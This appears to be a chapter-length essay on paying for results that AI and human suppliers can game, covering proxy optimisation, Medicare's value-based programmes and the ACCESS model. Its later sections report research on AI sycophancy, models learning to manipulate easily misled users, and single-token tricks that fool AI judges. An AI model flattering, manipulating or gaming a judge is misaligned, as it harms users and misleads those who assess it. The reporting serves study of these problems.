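This conclusion follows almost directly from how they define security, which doesn't count the accidents a country avoids at home. Suppose instead that caution lowers a country's security by 2 points but prevents accidents that would have lowered its own security by 1.5 points and its rival's by another 1.5. A country that is careful alone loses half a point. If both are careful, each loses 2 points and gains 3, so they need an agreement. But if a country's caution saved it 2.5 points at home, it would gain by being careful whatever its rival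 did. As before, countries need a treaty only where b is smaller than c.

A single country can also impose its rules on foreign companies that sell there, just as it could tax their AI sales. This works best for countries with large markets. If compliance costs a company $2 billion a year, it will comply to keep a market that earns it $10 billion, but it will leave one that earns it $500 million. Small countries would have to adopt rules together or copy those of a larger one.

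Hospitals, schools and courts are easier still to protect, because most people use the ones near them. Exporters are harder to protect, because a company that has to employ checkers at home must compete abroad with companies that don't, and its government cannot charge those competitors for the difference. Catalini and colleagues hope that a country with strict rules could gain an advantage because buyers would trust its products. That may be true of medical software, where a mistake can kill someone, but it seems less likely for products such as hammers.

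Protecting local services could also weaken a country over time. If its rules cut annual growth from 4 to 2 per cent, a rival that started at the same size and kept growing at 4 per cent would have an economy about twice as large after 35 years. The country might still be rich and well governed, but would find it harder to resist military or commercial pressure from the rival.

Coordination between governments has barely begun. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Neither country accepted a limit on the AI it builds. Better information about incidents could help them negotiate a limit, but they would also need inspections that both sides trust.

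The claim that only coordination can keep people in charge is therefore too strong for most everyday institutions. It is much more convincing for armed forces and the development of the most powerful AI systems, where being slower than a rival could be disastrous and no customer pays extra for human judgement. A country can decide by itself to keep human judges and doctors, but it would take a much greater risk if it alone made its air defences wait for a person's approval.

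## Can benefit to people be measured well enough to pay for?

A tax, fine or contract can reward companies for serving people only if somebody can tell whether they have. A regulator can count the insurance claims a person has checked, but the count doesn't show how carefully she read them. Blood pressure is easy to measure, loneliness is harder, and a patient's trust in her doctor is harder still. A buyer who pays for what is easy to measure will usually get more of it, perhaps at the expense of everything else.

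### Paying for one task at the expense of another

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why many employers pay a fixed wage even when they could measure part of the work. If pay depends on test scores, teachers have a reason to spend more time on the skills the tests cover and less on curiosity, creative thinking and conversation. A bonus therefore affects how people divide their attention as well as how hard they work.

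Write B₁ for the value of an extra hour spent on tested skills and B₂ for the value of an extra hour spent on everything else. Let k be the number of hours that a teacher takes away from everything else for each hour she adds to tested skills. If test scores measure her effort without error, the best bonus for an hour spent on tested skills is:

bonus = B₁ − k × B₂

Suppose that an hour of teaching tested skills is worth $30, an hour of other teaching is worth $40, and each added hour on tested skills takes half an hour from other teaching. The best bonus for that added hour is $10, which is the $30 gained minus the $20 lost. If the added hour takes a full hour from other teaching, the same calculation gives minus $10, and the school is better off paying no bonus. Luck in the test results also lowers the best bonus, because cautious teachers dislike pay that depends on chance.

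The case for a fixed wage depends on people doing some good work without a bonus. That seems true of most teachers but is less obvious for a company, which may cut any service that doesn't affect its income.

The same reasoning explains why contracts to renovate a house rarely penalise delay, although delays are common and annoying. The homeowner also wants courtesy and attention to detail, which she can't easily specify, and a builder racing to meet a deadline would neglect them. Commercial buildings are more standardised, so buyers can check their quality and safely penalise delay.

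Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest splitting jobs so that one person does the easily measured work under strong incentives and another does the rest for steadier pay. An employer can also restrict competing activities instead of paying people to avoid them. Splitting jobs works less well when one task depends on another. A carer who helps a patient wash may be the first to notice that the patient is confused, and would have less chance to notice if a machine did the washing.

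### When a measure leaves something out

A teacher who cares about her pupils may hold back from exploiting a badly designed bonus, but software that maximises a score has no such restraint unless somebody builds it in. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the designers of AI systems to people who write contracts, because both must state what they want in terms that leave some of it out.

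*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world where people value several things and limited resources force trade-offs between them. A machine is given a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, that covers only some of these things. It keeps raising its score on the proxy for as long as it can. The paper proves that if this process settles, everything the proxy omits ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the machine could take a little more from it to raise the score.

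Their example is a platform that recommends content. People value its advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community, and the overall benefit is the sum of the four. The squares of the four scores cannot add up to more than 100, so each extra point costs more than the last. Suppose that the platform measures only revenue and quality, that no score can fall below zero, and that variety and well-being start high:

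| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Variety | Well-being | Proxy | Overall benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and overall benefit rise together, so an early trial would make the proxy look good. After the halfway point, the proxy keeps rising while people become worse off.

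The minimum need not be terrible. If the law kept variety and well-being at 4 or above, revenue and quality could reach only about 5.8 each, and the overall benefit would be 19.7, close to the best possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss can grow without limit only under further conditions. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted thing must be able to fall very low. A chemical company that neglects safety can kill people, while the harm from a school neglecting music is limited.

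One proposed remedy is to stop the machine from changing anything outside its proxy, so that any improvement in the proxy is a real gain. But in the example, variety and well-being would stay at 7, leaving no room to raise the other two. The platform would avoid the later loss but also miss the rise from 16 to 20.

The other remedy is to change the proxy over time. People would reward whatever currently adds most to the overall benefit per unit of resources, and would stop once all four scores reached 5. This works only if the machine does not waste resources, moves slowly enough for people to react and lets them change its goal. If it might do great damage for a tiny gain, people can rule out a loss only by switching it off at once. They also need at least a rough measure of well-being to notice that it has become scarce.

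Adding rewards for intermediate steps to the proxy can make matters worse. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for a step towards a goal can lead a machine to abandon the goal. For example, suppose the government pays an employment agency $2,000 for finding a woman a job, and this takes the agency 40 weeks, so it earns $50 a week. If the government also pays $100 for each week she spends in training, the agency earns twice as much a week by keeping her in training and never finding her a job.

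### People who lose out

These models treat people's benefit as a single total, but a bad proxy can help some people and exclude others. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) documents the best-known case. American hospitals used the algorithm to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. It predicted the cost of each patient's care, because sicker patients were expected to cost more.

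Black patients had cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had poorer access to care. The algorithm therefore rated them as less needy. Among patients whose scores were just high enough to qualify automatically for the programme, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this gap would raise the Black share of those who qualified from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

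The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so testing its accuracy would not have revealed the bias. The researchers worked with its manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84 per cent. The correction was fairly easy because hospitals already had records of patients' illnesses. An algorithm that neglected patients whose illnesses no doctor had recorded would be much harder to correct.

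In 2024, a new federal rule required hospitals and insurers that receive federal health money to make reasonable efforts, starting in May 2025, to find and reduce discrimination by tools that support decisions about patients. The rule gives them a reason to look for such problems, but outsiders still rarely get the combination of predictions, health records and costs that let Obermeyer and colleagues find this one.

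A more recent case concerns the insurer UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary naviHealth used software to estimate how long older patients would need care after leaving hospital. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the estimate. That target rewards staff for agreeing with the software, even if a patient recovers unusually slowly. In 2024 a Senate subcommittee reported that UnitedHealth's insurance arm refused 22.7 per cent of requests for post-hospital care in 2022, up from 10.9 per cent in 2020. The timing does not prove that the software caused the increase, and the company says the software guides care but does not decide coverage.

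### Paying American doctors for results

Health care in the United States is the largest test of paying for results. Most payments still depend on how many visits and procedures doctors provide. Value-based payment instead depends partly on patients' health or on how much their care costs. Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, has tried many versions.

Medicare's largest permanent program of this kind, the Shared Savings Program, lets groups of doctors and hospitals keep part of the savings if their patients cost less than expected and the groups meet quality standards. Legal 500's *CMS Finalizes Major Changes Designed To Grow The Medicare Shared Savings Program* (2026) reports 511 groups with 12.6 million patients. Suppose Medicare expects a group's 10,000 patients to cost $12,000 each and they cost $11,700. The group has saved $3 million and, with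 a 50 per cent share, keeps half. But if Medicare then lowers the expected cost to $11,700, the group will earn nothing for keeping costs at that level. This "ratchet effect" gives the group a reason not to save too much at once. From 2027, Medicare will reduce the effect by giving groups more credit for past savings.

Stronger incentives have not clearly produced better results for Medicare. According to National Law Review's *What CMS's 2027 Fee Schedule Changes Mean for Shared Savings Program ACOs*, groups in a track that let them keep 50 per cent of the savings saved Medicare more than those in a track that let them keep 75 per cent. This is partly because Medicare keeps only a quarter of the savings in the second track, so groups there would have to save twice as much for Medicare to gain the same amount. The groups also chose their own track, so they may have differed in other ways.

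The overall savings have been modest. Medicare reported a net saving of about $2.1 billion from the shared savings programme in 2023, or a little under $200 per patient. But the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the experiments run by Medicare's Innovation Center raised federal spending by $5.4 billion in their first decade. Barr (2026), in *VBC Risk Is Outpacing Provider Readiness, CMS Must Act*, attributes the mixed results of value-based programmes partly to clinics that lack the data systems and staff they need. If so, a small practice that treats patients well may still lose money under these programmes because it measures its work badly.

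Medicare's penalties for readmissions show how a narrow measure can mislead. Since 2012, hospitals have lost money if too many patients with certain illnesses come back within 30 days. Gupta and colleagues found that after the penalties began, the 30-day readmission rate for heart failure patients fell from 20.0 to 18.4 per cent, but their 30-day death rate rose from 7.2 to 8.6 per cent. Other researchers doubt that the penalties caused the increase, since deaths had begun to rise earlier. Hospitals could also improve their figures without helping anyone by keeping returning patients under observation, which did not count as readmission.

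Any fair payment for results also has to adjust for how sick patients already were, and that adjustment creates another opportunity for gaming. Medicare pays private insurers more for members with more serious diagnoses. The health department's inspector general estimated that insurers received $7.5 billion for 2023 based on diagnoses that appeared only in special assessments and related reviews of records, with no other evidence that the patients had received treatment. Some of those diagnoses were probably correct, but then the patients seem to have gone without care that the insurers were paid to cover.

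### Medicare's ACCESS model

Medicare's newest experiment, ACCESS, pays for technology-supported care and ties much of the payment to patients' health. It will run from July 2026 to June 2036. *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications*, from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, sets out the rules. A clinic receives a fixed amount for each patient and may use people, software or both. The first conditions covered include high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic muscle and joint pain, depression and anxiety.

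The targets depend on each patient's starting point. For example, a patient with high blood pressure meets hers if the upper reading falls by 10 points or ends below 130. Medicare pays up to half the annual amount during the year and holds back the rest until it knows the results. In the first year, a clinic earns the full amount if at least 50 per cent of its patients meet all their targets. If fewer do, its payment falls in proportion, but never below half the full amount.

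Suppose that a clinic has 1,000 patients and the full payment is $400 each. If it faces no other deduction, it would receive:

| Patients who meet all their targets | Payment to the clinic |
|---|---|
| 10% | $200,000 |
| 25% | $200,000 |
| 40% | $320,000 |
| 50% | $400,000 |
| 80% | $400,000 |

Between 25 and 50 per cent, each additional success brings in $800, twice the clinic's ordinary payment for a patient. Above 50 per cent, further successes bring in nothing, so a clinic that expects to pass the threshold has no direct financial reason to help the patients who are still struggling. CMS plans to raise the threshold in later years. It will also publish each clinic's results, adjusted for how sick its patients are, so a clinic could still gain patients by doing better than the threshold requires.

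Clinics also have a reason to prefer easy patients. If patients have an 80 per cent chance of meeting each target and the chances are independent, someone with four targets has only a 41 per cent chance of meeting them all. Yet the clinic receives the same payment for her as for a patient in the same track with one target. CMS limits the reasons for dropping a patient, but it allows a clinic to drop one it has lost contact with despite a good-faith effort. Because CMS counts only completed 12-month periods, a clinic might benefit if patients who were doing badly lost touch before their period ended.

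To guard against false results, Medicare requires readings such as blood pressure to come straight from authorised devices and be time-stamped, according to the Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Will Health Technology Meet the Affordability Moment?* (2026). This makes it harder to invent a number, but chance can still make a clinic look successful. A patient whose blood pressure averages 150 might read 160 when she enrols and 150 a year later, with no treatment. If Medicare accepted a single reading as her starting point, the clinic would get credit for an improvement that never happened. A comparison with similar patients who had not joined would reveal this.

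The multitask problem remains even if every reading is accurate. Medicare covers drugs separately, at no cost to the clinic, so another prescription may be an easier way for the clinic to meet a target than months of coaching. Blood pressure targets also do not measure the dizziness that a higher dose can cause. ACCESS reduces this risk by splitting the work, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest. The patient keeps her own doctor, who can charge about $30 for reviewing the clinic's updates, whatever the results.

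Another deduction could weaken this protection. A clinic loses money if more than 10 per cent of its patients get certain overlapping services elsewhere, such as a new physiotherapy assessment for the same back pain. The rule helps keep Medicare from paying twice, but it also gives the clinic a reason to talk a patient out of seeking a second opinion. CMS caps this deduction at 25 per cent and applies only the larger of the two deductions.

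PHTI's *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026) explains that paying for each service would let a clinic use AI to produce far more billable work at little extra cost. ACCESS instead pays relatively little per patient, which gives clinics a strong reason to automate care. This could save money and help people who rarely see a doctor, but it also makes replacing clinicians more profitable. PHTI thinks payment for results suits conditions with measurable, validated outcomes that follow directly from the treatment. It suits general practice less well, because a patient may have several illnesses and see several doctors, so nobody can tell whose care made her better.

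ACCESS started on 5 July 2026, and about 160 organisations had joined by September. On 15 September CMS announced that it would add heart failure, chronic lung disease, addiction and help with quitting smoking in spring 2027 (Mondaq, *CMS Expands ACCESS Model To Cover More Chronic Conditions*). Health plans that cover 165 million Americans have promised to adopt similar payments. By late November, CMS was sending patients letters about the model, according to a notice from a pharmacists' association, NCPA's *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS* (2026). No patient can complete a 12-month period before July 2027, so this growth shows interest in the model but isn't evidence that it works.

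The expansion will bring in patients whose needs are harder to reduce to a target. In Hospice News' *CMS Adds New Chronic Condition Options to ACCESS Model* (2026), two leaders of the Center to Advance Palliative Care call technology "at most a supplemental resource" for such patients. These patients need time with clinicians to discuss their circumstances and goals. If a woman with advanced heart failure chooses comfort over more treatment, good care could worsen her clinic's measured results.

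### AI as an assessor

Cheaper measurement could reduce some of these problems. If a trained interviewer costs $40 per patient and software costs $1, using software to follow up 10,000 patients cuts the cost from $400,000 to $10,000. The buyer can then afford to ask about pain, loneliness and trust as well as blood pressure. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, measuring neglected tasks better would let a buyer safely offer stronger incentives. Market intermediaries depend on this kind of assessment, and thick models of value are meant to help assessors ask about the right things.

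But a supplier can raise a satisfaction score by pleasing people instead of helping them. AI researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that people sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one, and so did AI models trained to predict people's preferences. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering, and said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

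*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested how sycophantic models affect people. Participants discussed personal conflicts with a model that either took their side or did not. Those whose model took their side became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. A contract that paid for satisfaction or continued use would therefore have rewarded the model that made people less willing to resolve their conflicts.

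Average benefit can hide the worst cases. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others well. If 200 of a service's 10,000 customers were easy to manipulate, an auditor who checked 100 customers at random would expect to find only two of them. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that models can learn this behaviour, but not how often they would in a real service.

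Suppliers could also try to fool the assessor directly. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that a single colon, or an empty opening phrase about solving the problem step by step, could lead AI judges to mark an answer correct. They trained a judge that resisted these tricks much better. But a supplier with its own AI can test thousands of new tricks, so a reliable assessor may stop being reliable within a year.

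Random audits by people would help against outright cheating. If a false report earns a supplier $24 and auditors catch 5 per cent of false reports, a fine of more than $480 makes cheating unprofitable on average. Audits work less well against flattery, because the customer believes the service has helped her. An assessor could instead ask her about events, such as whether she has seen a friend this month, compare her answers with those of people who did not use the service, and ask again long after she stopped using it.

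AI can also make measurement more expensive if both sides use it to fight over the result. PHTI describes a "bot war" in which insurers use software to reject or delay care, while hospitals use it to contest those decisions and bill as much as they can. Both sides argue faster, and premiums pay for both. AI assessors seem likely to help most where they can compare what people say with evidence that the supplier cannot influence. They seem least reliable for companionship and advice, where the supplier talks to the customer every day and can shape her opinion of it.

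### Exit, appeal and a vote

Another approach is to give people power over the supplier and rely less on measuring their benefit. A patient who can leave a clinic does not have to prove that it treated her badly or explain why she is leaving. ACCESS lets patients use other services and move to another clinic. But the right to move can be gamed when payment depends on it. Medicare pays the higher first-year rate again when a patient moves, so two clinics could earn more by exchanging patients.

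Being able to leave a service protects people only if they have a better one to go to. It does little for a patient whom no clinic wants because her illness is expensive or hard to improve. People may also stay with a sycophantic service that makes them feel good but harms them.

An appeal is more useful to someone who cannot leave. The reviewer judges a single decision, such as whether this patient needs another week of care, and does not have to measure well-being in general. The health research organisation KFF found that private Medicare insurers fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed only 11.7 per cent of the refusals, but 81.7 per cent of those appeals succeeded at least in part. People probably appealed the strongest cases, so the other refusals may have been wrong less often. Still, about 2.8 million refusals went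 unchallenged, and an insurer that expects few appeals can save money by refusing too often.

AI could prepare an appeal in minutes, but the insurer's AI could reject it just as fast. An independent human reviewer would keep this from becoming another contest between machines. If the insurer had to pay for every review it lost, it would also have a reason to decide correctly the first time. These rules need a record of each decision and its reasons, which is much easier to produce than a score for how well a patient's life is going.

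Voting could help with the problem that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identify, because somebody has to revise the measure when it starts to do harm. Patients could elect a panel each year to decide which results count towards payment. If a clinic met its blood pressure targets but became impossible to reach by phone, the panel could add waiting times to the measure. Members would only have to agree on what had become worst, without putting a value on everything they cared about. But a majority could still neglect a small group. If 5 per cent of patients were dying and wanted long conversations with a doctor, the rest might choose shorter waiting times. The small group would therefore need a right to care that the panel could not remove.

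The rights to leave, appeal and vote don't replace a supplier's ordinary incentives, so they may not give a company reason to develop a treatment or reach people who have never heard of it. Payment for results can. The two approaches seem to work best together, with moderate payments for results that are hard to fake and enforceable rights to cover what the payments leave out. If a clinic's bonus for each patient who met her targets were $20 instead of $800, the clinic would have less reason to invest in her health, but also much less reason to avoid sick patients or discourage them from going elsewhere.
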